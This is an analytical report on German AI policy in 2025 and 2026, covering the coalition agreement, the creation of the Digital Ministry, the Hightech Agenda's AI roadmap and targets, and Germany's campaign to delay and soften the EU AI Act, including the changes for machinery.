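# Germany's AI policy under the Merz government: the Digital Ministry, the Hightech Agenda and the AI Act

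## February to May 2025: the coalition agreement and the new Digital Ministry

Friedrich Merz has led Germany's federal government since 6 May 2025. It is a coalition of his Christian Democratic Union (CDU), its Bavarian sister party the Christian Social Union (CSU), and the Social Democratic Party (SPD). The parties took office aiming to make Germany an "AI nation". To do this, they founded the country's first federal digital ministry and began a research programme with AI as one of its six key technologies. They also pressed the EU to loosen and delay its AI rules.

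Olaf Scholz's government of SPD, Greens and Free Democrats collapsed in November 2024, which led to an early election on 23 February 2025. The CDU and CSU won 28.5 percent of the vote. The far-right AfD came second with 20.8 percent, but no other party would govern with it, so only the SPD, with 16.4 percent, could give Merz a two-party majority. Talks began in working groups on 13 March. Group 3, "Digital", handled AI under Manuel Hagel (CDU), Reinhard Brandl (CSU) and Armand Zorn (SPD), as the law firm Noerr reported in *On artificial intelligence in the coalition negotiations* (2025). On 9 April the party leaders presented a 144-page coalition agreement, *Verantwortung für Deutschland* ("Responsibility for Germany").

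A coalition agreement is a political commitment that nobody can enforce in court, although ministries and parliament treat it as their guideline for the whole term, as the IT lawyer Haar (2025) explains in *Coalition agreement 2025*. The partners also agreed not to outvote one another in cabinet. The agreement's vague sentences are therefore important, because they often cover points on which one side can still refuse.

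Until then, no single minister had been responsible for digital policy. In December 2021, Scholz had issued a decree moving "operational" digital projects from the Chancellery to a combined ministry for digital affairs and transport (cited in Deutscher Bundestag, 2024). The interior ministry kept online public services and federal IT, and the economy ministry was responsible for the digital economy. The economy and justice ministries drafted the first German bill on enforcing the EU's AI rules. The federal court of audit (Bundesrechnungshof) reported in *Information über den beabsichtigten Einzelplan 24* (2025) that five ministries and the Chancellery had previously handled the new ministry's tasks.

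### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state, so the German parliament cannot weaken it. A national law only determines who enforces the rules and by what procedure.

The AI Act's duties rise with the risk a system poses. A government bill before the Bundestag lists the main layers: bans on certain practices, special requirements for high-risk systems, and transparency rules for some others. Social scoring is banned, for example, and a chatbot has to disclose that it is a machine. Most everyday software, such as a spam filter, carries no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models on which other firms build their products.

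An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive fields of use, including biometric identification, critical infrastructure, hiring, education and access to public benefits. A system used in one of these fields is high-risk unless it does only a narrow or preparatory task that poses no significant risk to people. The second is through Annex I, which lists EU product laws. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law already requires an outside body to check the product. The heise online article *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* gives toys and motorboats as examples, but machinery and medical devices matter more to German industry.

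The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs and make human oversight possible. It must then show that the system conforms before selling it. The original timetable staggered these duties:

| Date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
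| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including high-risk duties under Annex III |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |

These dates were in law when the coalition negotiators met, and Germany's first deadline was less than five months away. An amending EU regulation changed part of the timetable in 2026.

### What the coalition agreement contains on AI

The term "AI nation" appears in the coalition agreement's opening chapter, on the economy. CDU, CSU and SPD explain in one sentence that it means "massive investments" in cloud and AI infrastructure and in combining AI with robotics, but they don't specify an amount.

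Koalitionsarbeitsgruppe 3 (2025), the digital working group's report of 22 March, gives the total extra cost of its proposals as "XYZ" million euros, a placeholder, above a table whose yearly columns are empty. The negotiators noted 20 billion euros at EU level and an unknown federal share for gigafactories, the very large computing centres that the EU wants to help finance. They had sent the table to the finance ministry for checking at about 11:30 the night before and had not yet received an answer.

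Computing is the most concrete part of the coalition agreement's AI programme. In the digital chapter, the parties promise to bring "at least one" of the European AI gigafactories to Germany. The research chapter describes the same project as a programme of 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. It places the project within the Hightech Agenda, which the research ministry later worked out. A German government can bid and pay for such a site, but it could not keep the promise alone because the EU selects the winners.

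The coalition parties plan a Deutschland-Stack, a shared set of software components and services, including AI and cloud services, for federal, state and local authorities. It should work with systems elsewhere in Europe and make the state less dependent on individual suppliers. The parties also want the state to become an "anchor customer" of the digital economy, a large and dependable buyer whose orders help young firms grow. The KI Bundesverband (2025), the association of German AI companies, singled out this pledge and the one on AI infrastructure for praise on the day of publication, and added that measures had to follow quickly.

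The parties promise small and medium-sized firms and start-ups AI test environments, where companies can try out a system under supervision before selling it. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one. In *The role of artificial intelligence in the 21st legislative period* (2025), its analysis of the final coalition agreement, the law firm Noerr expected Germany to go beyond this minimum.

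The coalition agreement devotes much less space to safety. The parties promise to support ecological, social and economic sustainability "as well as AI Safety" in the development of key technologies. The term appears in English, without a definition, a budget or an institution. The parties had not disputed the wording, which appears outside the brackets marking disagreements in the March paper. The sentence does not make clear whether "AI Safety" refers to reliable factory software or to the dangers of very capable models. The parties also promise civil society and trade unions "appropriate participation", without specifying who would take part or in what. The law firm Noerr identified one clause of the AI Act that unions might use to press for this participation. It allows member states to keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers when employers use AI.

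Critics in civil society were more worried about the agreement's security plans. The coalition wants to let security authorities run automated, AI-based data analysis and compare biometric data with publicly accessible images and text online. Haar reports that the digital-rights outlet netzpolitik.org and the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, saw the plans as a threat to fundamental rights.

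### The sentences on the AI Act

The passage on the AI Act changed twice within three weeks. In a draft of 19 March (AG 3 Digitales, 2025), the negotiators wrote that the Act "should be revised" to favour innovation and reduce bureaucracy. Three days later, the demand was in square brackets, which marked disputed points, and the negotiators had added a fallback that the Act should "at least" be developed further as its technical and legal details took shape. The paper leaked, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported the possible demand on 26 March in *Germany's new government may ask for EU AI Act revision*. Sifted, a start-up news site, found German AI companies rallying behind it.

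Only the fallback is still recognisable in the final text. The parties will work to reduce burdens on business "in the course of the technical and legal specifications" of the Act. The Act states many duties in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards and Commission guidelines, which largely determine how many documents a manufacturer has to produce and how many tests it has to run. Germany can argue for lighter versions of both without amending the Act, although a standard cannot abolish a duty or change when it applies.

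The coalition agreement does not explicitly repeat the controversial demand to adapt the AI Act at European level, and Noerr concluded two days after publication that the demand had been dropped. But the agreement does say, in a sentence found in neither March paper, that the parties will adapt European digital legislation "accordingly" in view of the "dynamic development in this area". The area is evidently AI, since the sentence directly follows two about the AI Act, and the Act is the EU's main digital law on AI. The German also contains a grammatical slip, a singular adjective before what must be a plural noun, which is consistent with a late insertion but does not prove one.

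More plausibly, the demand survived in a less precise form. It no longer has an addressee, and it now covers EU digital law in general. It also promises more than a national government can deliver, because only the European Commission can propose a change to the AI Act, and the European Parliament and the member states have to pass it. "We will adapt" can therefore only mean that Germany will push for a change. Both sides of the coalition could accept this wording. The SPD had signed no sentence calling for a revision of the AI Act, while the CDU and CSU had one they could cite when the government began to seek a revision within months.

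The agreement is clearer on the national law, which the parties want to be "innovation-friendly and low in bureaucracy", with a central service point for companies and market supervision that is not fragmented. On supervision, the parties were responding to a dispute between authorities. The data protection authorities of the federal government and the sixteen states had repeatedly offered to supervise AI as well, and companies feared that they would interpret the same rule in different ways. The previous government's draft gave supervision of AI in regulated products to the authorities that already check those products, and everything else to the Federal Network Agency, the regulator for telecommunications and energy. Noerr took the sentence on supervision as a sign that the new coalition would keep to this plan.

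The March paper included a bracketed commitment to an EU directive on liability for AI, but in the coalition agreement the parties promise only to examine whether European liability rules need adjusting.

### The decree of 6 May 2025

In their draft of 19 March, the coalition negotiators planned a Digital Ministry with its own digital budget and the power to approve all federal IT spending. The paper of 22 March no longer mentioned the ministry, and Noerr concluded that the negotiators seemed to have abandoned the idea. The final agreement mentions it only in the list that divides the ministries among the parties, where it goes to the CDU.

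Its powers therefore came from the Chancellor. On his first day in office Merz signed the decree that the federal law gazette printed three days later, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (2025). With it he created the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS) and took powers for it from six places:

| Previous owner | What went to the Digital Ministry |
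|---|---|
| Chancellery | Basic questions of digital policy, strategic foresight, behavioural science |
| Interior | Digital administration, steering of federal IT, federal networks and their security, general IT purchasing |
| Transport | Digital and data policy, digital infrastructure |
| Economy | Digital economy, law on data use, digital sovereignty, investment screening, cutting of bureaucracy |
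| Finance | Most of the federal IT centre (ITZBund), the government's sovereign cloud |
| Justice | Lead role in implementing the AI Act, offices for better lawmaking |

The AI Act is the only item in the decree that has AI in its name. The rest of AI policy falls under broader headings, and much of it went to other ministries. Merz moved the Hightech Agenda, the gigafactories, the development of digital technologies and SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, from the economy ministry to the research ministry under Dorothee Bär of the CSU. The economy ministry kept industrial policy, and under the coalition agreement it was also to host an expert commission on competition and AI. Different ministers therefore led on AI rules and on the largest AI investment in the programme.

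The ministry's strongest new power is the right to approve or reject all significant IT spending by other ministries and their agencies. Merz exempted defence, the police and security tasks of the interior ministry, the foreign intelligence service and the tax administration, and left the details to a later agreement between the ministries.

Merz chose Karsten Wildberger, a manager from outside politics, to lead the ministry. Wildberger, born in 1969, trained as a physicist, worked as a consultant and then held senior posts at telecommunications companies and the energy group E.ON. Before joining the cabinet he ran Ceconomy, the parent company of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn. In an interview with the Financial Times, *Germany's new deregulation chief vows to be more subtle than Elon Musk*, he said that a professional toolkit runs "from a screwdriver to a small hammer" and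 that "execution is everything". He said of the AI Act, "We regulate before the market is there", and added that it was sometimes better to pause and think again.

His ministry's mission statement, BMDS's *A Breakthrough for Germany*, reads more like a start-up's. The ministry claims a "special policy zone" in which it may decide faster and experiment more, and organises its work into eight "breakthrough projects" with measurable goals. It aims to cut reporting duties by 25 percent, but "Better AI" has no numerical target. That project aims to make AI "made in Germany" a seal of quality, with binding standards for fairness and transparency. The ministry's example is a health insurer that uses AI to review applications for rehabilitation and lets applicants check which data it used. Such a system would probably count as high-risk under Annex III, so the ministry's own idea of good AI is quite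 close to the duties its minister considered premature.

### Early doubts about the ministry's power

Before the ministry existed, the industry association Bitkom argued in *Digitalaufsicht und Verwaltungsmodernisierung* (2025) that it would have influence only with responsibility for the core digital subjects, rights of coordination, a say over other ministries' plans and an adequate budget. The decree met many of these conditions. On 7 May, Bitkom (2025) welcomed the right of consent in particular, objected to identity management staying with the interior ministry, and asked for a strong budget with responsibility for investment. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) expected the right of consent to give the ministry considerable control and hoped it would have sufficient resources.

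The Financial Times found deep scepticism in Berlin about whether Wildberger, a newcomer, could survive coalition politics and win over sixteen states while building a ministry. Some were betting that he would be the first minister to quit. Wildberger replied that he was no politician but had "always been a political person", and that one can change a system only from inside it. He also insisted that all of his roughly 600 staff would come from other ministries at no extra cost.

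This last claim holds only in part. In a letter of 19 June 2025, the Bundesministerium der Finanzen asked parliament's budget committee for 150 additional posts for the Digital Ministry (*Einwilligung des Haushaltsausschusses in die Ausbringung von Planstellen und Stellen*, 2025). In exchange, the government would give up posts of equal value in the finance and defence budgets. Those posts were vacant, so deleting them would save no salaries, and actual spending could rise even though the staffing plan stayed balanced. The Bundesrechnungshof put the annual cost of the 150 posts at about 20 million euros. It recorded 25 more posts in September and gave the ministry's planned final size as about 700.

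Thirteen of the new posts were for the right of consent. The government set the thresholds for this right in late 2025. According to heise online's *Approval Requirement*, ministries need approval for IT projects above 500,000 euros a year or 3 million in total, and for any of strategic importance. The Digital Ministry can refuse a project but cannot award a replacement contract itself. This respects the constitutional principle that each minister runs his or her own department, but it falls well short of the central budget in the March draft. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation (2025) had described the right as a new instrument of digital policy. Its expert Stefan Heumann told heise online that it was probably the ministry's most important instrument, though a real digital budget would have gone much further. Moritz Heuberger, a Green member of parliament, also saw great progress.

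In July 2026 the Bundesrechnungshof (2026) found that the right was in operation but that the ministry had examined only some of the projects reported to it. No rule settled what other ministries had to do with its conditions and advice. The ministry's small staff may explain why it did not examine every project. The missing rule is a more serious problem, because if other ministries can ignore its conditions, the ministry has few options between full approval and a veto.

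Merz's decree had given the ministries until 1 August 2025 to settle the transfers, but the budget took longer. On 10 July Wildberger told parliament that his ministry still had no budget of its own and was negotiating with the Chancellery and five ministries (Bundesregierung, 2025). The talks were unfinished in October, when the Bundesrechnungshof provisionally put spending on the ministry's tasks at 5.7 billion euros for 2026. It could not yet tell how much of the federal IT centre's money would be transferred. In November the budget committee approved about 4.47 billion euros, according to heise online's *Bundestag Approves 4.47 Billion Euros for Digital Ministry in 2026*. Roughly half of that, 2.3 billion, was for broadband. The Deutschland-Stack, with 256 million euros, was the closest to AI of the main items the auditors had listed.

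## July 2025 to May 2026: the Hightech Agenda and its targets for AI

On 30 July 2025, the cabinet adopted the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, a federal plan for research and innovation policy. The coalition parties had promised it in their agreement, and the research ministry (BMFTR) had it ready in less than 100 days. The plan is not legally binding, and every measure in it depends on available budget funds.

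BMFTR's *Hightech Agenda Deutschland* concentrates on six key technologies: AI, quantum technologies, microelectronics, biotechnology, fusion and climate-neutral energy, and climate-neutral mobility. For each it sets goals and names "flagship measures", many with a start date. In a statement to parliament, the government called this a "radical new start" because earlier strategies had aimed at a broad framework and this one sets priorities (Bundesregierung, 2026). The break is less sharp than that, since the agenda also covers five research fields, from space to the humanities, and nine "levers" such as venture capital and skilled immigration.

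The ministry chose technologies in which Germany has strong research and capable companies but needs to act quickly. For AI, it counts world-class research, industrial robotics and good industrial data among the country's strengths. It also notes that research reaches the market slowly, that Germany has no large AI developer, and that its firms depend on foreign chips, cloud services and software.

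Figures in *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026) support this diagnosis. The chapter is by the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the federal government. Germany ranked fifth in the world for AI publications in 2024 but produced only nine notable AI models between 2023 and 2025, most of them from research institutes. The commission judges Germany and the EU to be strong in research, middling in patents and comparatively poor at developing innovative products.

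### Goals and flagship measures

The agenda sets three goals for AI. The first and best known is for Germany to generate ten percent of its economic output with AI by 2030. The other two are for AI to raise labour productivity and to become an important tool in research. The government planned a "robotics booster" for 2026, with projects on general-purpose robots, showcases for AI that acts in the physical world, and centres for testing and training. Other projects were to bring AI developers together with carmakers, chemical firms and hospitals, and with scientists working on materials, climate and energy. To help start-ups win public customers, the government promised to let public bodies buy innovative services from them for up to 100,000 euros by direct award.

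The second goal is to "measurably" improve access to computing power, data, software and AI chips. The main measure is the AI gigafactory from the coalition agreement. The ministry also promised more computing capacity for universities and a second stage for the AI service centres, which offer firms and researchers computing time and advice.

The third goal is for Germany to become a "central player" in the next generation of AI. The ministry announced funding for new kinds of models, starting in 2025, and a research programme on software engineering, starting in 2027. The government also intends to host the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments on AI, before its term ends.

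### The money

The agenda's AI chapter contains no budget. EFI puts the funds for AI at about 1.5 billion euros, but it is hard to establish how much of this is new. According to the federal government, the agenda as a whole draws largely on the special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, which parliament made possible in 2025 by allowing extra borrowing, and the Climate and Transformation Fund, which is older than the Merz government. Neither the agenda nor EFI's chapter shows how much of the 1.5 billion comes from each fund.

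Several measures continue existing programmes, including the AI service centres, the EXIST grants for university spin-offs and the AI research centres that the federal government and the states jointly finance. Germany is also providing one billion euros for a joint European project on industrial AI, which opened to applications in December 2025. The commission lists this sum separately and does not make clear whether it overlaps with the 1.5 billion.

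Experience with the previous national AI strategy suggests that the size of the budget may not be the main problem. That strategy had about five billion euros for 2018 to 2025, but only 2.8 billion had gone into projects by the end of 2024. The 2.2 billion left for the final year was more than the agenda now provides for AI.

Public money is a small part of Germany's total AI spending. The commission cites an estimate that public and private AI-related spending in Germany came to 22.1 billion euros in 2023. That was 0.53 percent of GDP, compared with 0.75 percent in the EU and 1.22 percent in the United States. Germany would have had to spend about nine billion euros more that year to match the EU average. The agenda can close a gap of that size only if it attracts a great deal of private investment.

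### From the launch to the roadmap

Merz opened the official launch in Berlin on 29 October 2025, which drew more than 800 people from research, business and start-ups. Participants in the AI session argued that Germany should find its own priorities and "leapfrog" a stage of development rather than rely on ever more data and computing power. From early 2026, the government invited states, researchers and companies to "partner dialogues". In May, the research ministry published the result, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Technologie-Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

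The roadmap contains 25 milestones. Eight of them belong to a new fourth goal, on AI in health care. The ministry describes its method as starting from a desired result and working back to the measures needed. Each milestone therefore has a year, a short justification, one or more indicators and a list of partners, including the ministries involved. Seven examples show the range:

| Milestone | Year | Indicator | Federal bodies named |
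|---|---|---|---|
| Over half of small and medium-sized manufacturers use AI in core processes | 2029 | Share of these firms | Labour, economy and research ministries |
| Four times as many AI start-ups as in 2025 | 2030 | Number of start-ups (target: 4,000) | Economy, research, digital and environment ministries |
| EU gigafactory running in Germany | 2028 | Start of operation | Research and digital ministries |
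| Access to a powerful foundation model | 2027 | Publication, availability and use | Research and economy ministries |
| At least three European frontier AI labs | 2028 | Number of labs, private capital raised | SPRIND |
| A leading AI model, system or tool with German participation | 2030 | Publication, model size, benchmark results | Research ministry, SPRIND |
| Over 70 percent of health and care facilities use AI for documentation | 2028 | Number of facilities | Health ministry, drugs and medical devices regulator (BfArM), data protection commissioner (BfDI) |

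The target for manufacturers is demanding, though how demanding depends on how AI use is measured. Eurostat figures cited by EFI show that 26 percent of German firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 11.6 percent in 2023. If that pace continued, the share would pass 50 percent in 2029. But the figure covers all industries and any use of AI, so a firm that only drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs its production with AI. The roadmap gives no starting value for use in core processes, which is surely lower than 26 percent.

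The Mittelstand-Digital centres give small and medium-sized companies free advice on digital technology, and the ministry lists their further development among the measures for this milestone. There were 22 centres in early 2026, but their funding runs out by the end of the year, and the federal government has announced a "slimmed-down" network from 2027.

The start-up target has a similar problem. A fourfold increase to 4,000 implies about 1,000 AI start-ups in 2025. Using the company database Crunchbase, the commission counted 1,980 AI companies in Germany in February 2025, of which 31.3 percent, or about 620, were less than five years old. On this count, the number of start-ups would have to grow more than sixfold to reach the target.

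The milestones for advanced models are less strict. The leading model planned for 2030 may come from elsewhere in Europe as long as Germans take part, so a French model with a German partner could qualify. Publication is also a weak test for a foundation model, because a model soon falls behind if nobody keeps developing it. The commission therefore recommends that the government support a privately led European open-source model and that the EU and its member states be permanent customers. Teuken-7B, a publicly funded model from a Fraunhofer research project, is much smaller than the leading commercial models. It has seven billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training, while they have more than 500 billion.

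Safety plays a small part in the agenda's AI plans. The ministry wants AI "made in Germany" to be safe and trustworthy, in line with the AI Act, and it plans research on secure software. But none of the 25 milestones concerns the risks of very capable models, and the indicators for frontier labs and models do not include a safety test. One milestone calls for three specialised AI systems that stand out for safety, sustainability, efficiency or other qualities, so a system could count towards it on efficiency alone.

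It is also unclear who would answer for a missed target. Of the 17 milestones outside health care, 15 name more than one federal body, and the roadmap marks none as the lead. This partly reflects the division of AI policy between ministries, which Merz's decree left in place. The ministry describes the roadmap as a joint task of the federal government, the states, business and science, and calls the indicators and partners "first examples" that it will develop further. That is reasonable for targets no government can reach alone, but it makes the roadmap a weaker commitment than the dates suggest.

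### The gigafactory's new date

In July 2025 the government expected the gigafactory to start operating in mid-2027. The Hightech Agenda Deutschland roadmap of May 2026 moved the date to early 2028. Some of the delay was beyond Berlin's control, since the EU had not yet opened the competition for sites in early 2026.

EFI also has doubts about the funding. A gigafactory would cost an estimated three to five billion euros. The EU will pay at most 17 percent of the investment, and the member states involved must contribute at least as much as the EU. If the EU paid its maximum for a German site, the member states' share would be at least 510 to 850 million euros, which is large compared with the 1.5 billion euros for AI in the whole agenda.

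Running costs would be extra. Electricity is expensive in Germany, and the chips last only three to five years. The commission also asks who would use so much computing power. In the United States, much of the demand comes from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, which the commission believes have no European counterpart. Many users in Europe would be firms with little AI experience, which would need software and advice as well as chips.

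The commission still wants Europe to build more computing capacity. It recommends building the gigafactories in stages, choosing sites on economic grounds, and limiting how long operators must reserve free capacity for public use. The government responds in the roadmap by supporting bids led by industry. This may bring in customers early, but it does not settle who pays if a site cannot cover its costs.

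### What ten percent of economic output could mean

The ten percent target would have equalled about 420 billion euros in 2023. The commission's figures for AI spending, 22.1 billion euros or 0.53 percent of GDP, imply a German GDP of about 4.2 trillion euros that year. If GDP grew by three percent a year, including inflation, the target would equal about 520 billion euros in 2030.

The word "AI-based" is a difficulty because the government doesn't define it in the agenda or the roadmap. The definition matters because the estimates that the research ministry collected in the roadmap measure different things. The data company Statista forecasts the size of the German AI market, while the consultancy IW Consult estimates the value that AI could add to the economy, and separates the gains from AI infrastructure and research from the productivity gains.

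| What counts as "AI-based" | Available figure | Share of a GDP of 4.2 trillion euros |
|---|---|---|
| The market for AI products and services | 53 billion euros, forecast for 2032 | 1.3 percent |
| Value added from AI infrastructure and research | 110 billion euros, potential in 2034 | 2.6 percent |
| The same plus productivity gains from AI | 440 billion euros, potential in 2034 | 10.5 percent |
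| The entire output of firms that use AI | No figure; 26 percent of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025 | Probably well over 10 percent |

These figures are only roughly comparable, since a market's sales are not the same as value added and the forecasts are for different years. Even so, Germany would miss the target by a wide margin on the narrowest reading. On the broadest, it had probably met the target before the cabinet adopted it, because large firms produce much of the output and are the most likely to use AI. In 2025, 57 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used it.

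The third reading is probably closest to what the government meant. In the agenda, BMFTR cites studies that put the additional value from AI at 300 to 400 billion euros a year, and the upper end is close to ten percent of GDP. But IW Consult's figure of 440 billion euros is a potential for 2034, so Germany would have to realise nearly all of it four years early to meet the target. Statisticians would also have to work out how much of each firm's output is due to AI, which no company records in its accounts.

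The eight milestones under this goal cover test centres, start-ups, AI products and the share of women in AI, among other things. None of them measures AI's share of the economy, so reaching all eight would not show whether Germany had met the ten percent target.

### How the government wants to measure success

The government says it wants to be judged by the agenda's results, and notes that the commission had repeatedly called for clear priorities and measurable criteria. It promises a "360-degree monitoring" system for the whole agenda. A public dashboard is to show the state of each roadmap and Germany's position in each technology, with traffic lights for the trends. The government plans a first review of the roadmaps for spring 2027.

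A dashboard can show whether the number of start-ups has risen, but not whether the agenda caused the rise. EFI found no reliable evaluation of the effects of Germany's AI funding so far. The research ministry has announced an external analysis of the roadmaps' effects to accompany the dashboard. To separate these effects from those of the general spread of AI, the analysts would need comparisons, for example between similar firms with and without support. Such comparisons are much easier to set up before the funding is paid out.

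## 2025 and 2026: the German campaign to loosen and delay the AI Act

Between May 2025 and April 2026, Merz and his ministers demanded later dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties, lighter duties, and the removal of industrial products from the Act. The EU granted the delay in full and some of the lighter duties, but of the industrial products it removed only machinery.

### From "more time" to a one-year delay

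Wildberger was cautious at first. On taking office he called data protection and AI rules "cornerstones of the digital society" but said they should not become a brake on innovation, according to heise online's *New Digital Minister*. By 27 May 2025 he was calling for more time for companies and considered some of the Act's provisions outdated, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025). Bavaria's digital minister, Mehring, claims he was the first in Germany to publicly demand a postponement, also in May (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2026).

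In June, at a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Luxembourg, Wildberger said that Germany was open to later deadlines because the technical standards were late. Without these standards, each firm has to work out for itself matters such as how good its training data must be. Others went further. heise online's *AI Regulation* records that the Czech Republic proposed two extra years for some parts of the Act, while the Danish minister wanted a moratorium on all new digital rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, warned that even talk of a delay would make companies less willing to apply the rules, but she did not rule one out if the standards were not ready in time.

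German demands grew in October. The Bavarian cabinet decided to seek a temporary suspension of the AI rules through the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Bayern fordert Moratorium bei EU-KI-Regelung*, 2025). Three weeks later, *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described a draft paper from Wildberger's ministry that asked for a one-year delay, lighter duties for smaller firms and broader exemptions for research. The draft also proposed letting existing testing bodies assess AI and abolishing the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which public bodies and some companies examine how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they use it. This changed the ministry's case, because late standards are a good reason to postpone a duty but not to abolish it.

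On 18 November 2025 the German and French digital ministries hosted a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin, which Merz and President Macron attended. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said there that both governments supported a one-year delay of the high-risk rules, according to Brandstätter's *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime* (2025). CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* reports that Sweden and the Czech Republic had argued for a delay for months. Germany therefore had considerable support for its demand for a delay before the Commission acted.

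### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

The Commission presented the AI omnibus the next day. It proposed postponing the high-risk duties and tying their start to the publication of technical standards. It also proposed softening the duty to train staff in the use of AI. The KI Bundesverband (2025) welcomed the link to standards, along with relief for "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm.

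Tying the starting date to standards would have spared companies from having to comply before they knew how, but it also made the date harder to predict. The German Caritas association (DCV) opposed any delay because the high-risk rules protect disadvantaged people who use its services. If a delay was unavoidable, it wanted one fixed date, 2 October 2027, for all high-risk systems. In a paper published by the Bundestag, Bundesrat committees objected to softening the training duty and recommended that the federal government work to keep and extend it.

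Euronews (2025) reported that progressive members of the European Parliament and civil society groups saw the wider package as dismantling protections. The Commission hoped it would save billions of euros.

The proposal still did not include Germany's third demand. Its title named only the AI Act and an aviation law as laws to change. The Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, was added during the negotiations.

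### Merz in Hanover and the deal of 7 May

By spring 2026 the German campaign centred on the demand for an industrial exemption. Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026) reports that many entrepreneurs at the Hannover Messe, Germany's largest industrial fair, appealed to Merz to stop new regulation. In his speech there on 19 April, Merz said that industrial AI needed more freedom than consumer AI and promised to push "where possible, to exempt industrial AI" from rules he compared to a straitjacket, according to Rinke and Burger's *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026).

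The talks between the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament broke down at the end of April. They failed over how to treat high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already cover, as Köver explained in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (2026). Without an agreement, the first high-risk duties would have started on 2 August, before the standards were ready.

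The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It replaced the link to standards with fixed dates:

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties under Annex III, for example for hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
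| High-risk duties for products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National AI test environments | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Germany got the one-year delay it had asked for on products, and a sixteen-month delay for the systems in Annex III. In practice the delay can last longer, because a company that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same model under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. A provider of hiring software therefore has an incentive to release a version in November 2027 and change it little afterwards.

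The results on lighter duties were mixed. All small and medium-sized firms may now use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had reserved for the smallest. Testing bodies approved under existing product laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months. But the Act still requires fundamental rights impact assessments, and Germany's implementing law sets a fine of up to 50,000 euros for failing to carry one out, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026).

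Merz did not get the broad exemption he wanted for industrial AI. AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and boats remains subject to both the AI Act and the relevant product law. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the industry association DIGITALEUROPE called this a missed opportunity for medical device makers. The association says 95 percent of them are start-ups or small and medium-sized firms. Medical device makers may still get some relief, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the AI Act's duties it will limit for products whose own laws already protect people equally well.

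### An industrial robot before and after the change

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products covered by Section B, and the EU writes the AI requirements into the product laws instead. The omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B.

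The Commission now has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Federation of German Industries (BDI) wrote in *AI Act Omnibus* that AI in machinery will no longer automatically count as high-risk. That overstates the change, because the Act's classification rule still covers machinery and only the source of the duties is different.

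A factory robot arm might have an AI system that recognises people on camera and stops the arm before it hits them. That system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. If the machinery rules also require an outside body to check the robot, the system is high-risk. An AI system that only makes the arm work faster has no safety function under the amended definition, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone.

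The robot's manufacturer bears the burden of proof throughout, but what it has to prove changes:

| | Original plan, from August 2027 | Now, until the delegated act applies | After the delegated act, by August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable law | Machinery law and the AI Act's high-risk duties | Machinery law | Machinery Regulation with added AI requirements |
| What the manufacturer must prove | The robot is safe, and the AI system meets the Act's separate duties | The robot is safe, including the parts that depend on AI | The robot is safe, and the AI system meets the added requirements |
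| Standards it can use | Those for machinery and those for the AI Act | Those for machinery, and AI Act standards once available | New machinery standards for AI, or AI Act standards until these exist |

The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) point out that in the meantime the manufacturer must assess the AI system's risks using current technical standards, and should follow the state of science and technology to avoid liability. The manufacturer does not yet have to meet AI-specific legal duties, such as those on training data or automatic logs.

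### The argument about double regulation

Supporters of the machinery exemption argue that the manufacturer would have had to prove the safety of one component under two laws, with two sets of documents and possibly two assessments. The EU accepted that the laws "might lead to overlaps", but stated in the same regulation that the AI Act's requirements complement product laws without duplicating them, and that companies can already build AI checks into their existing risk and quality management. The burden therefore probably came more from procedure than from identical duties.

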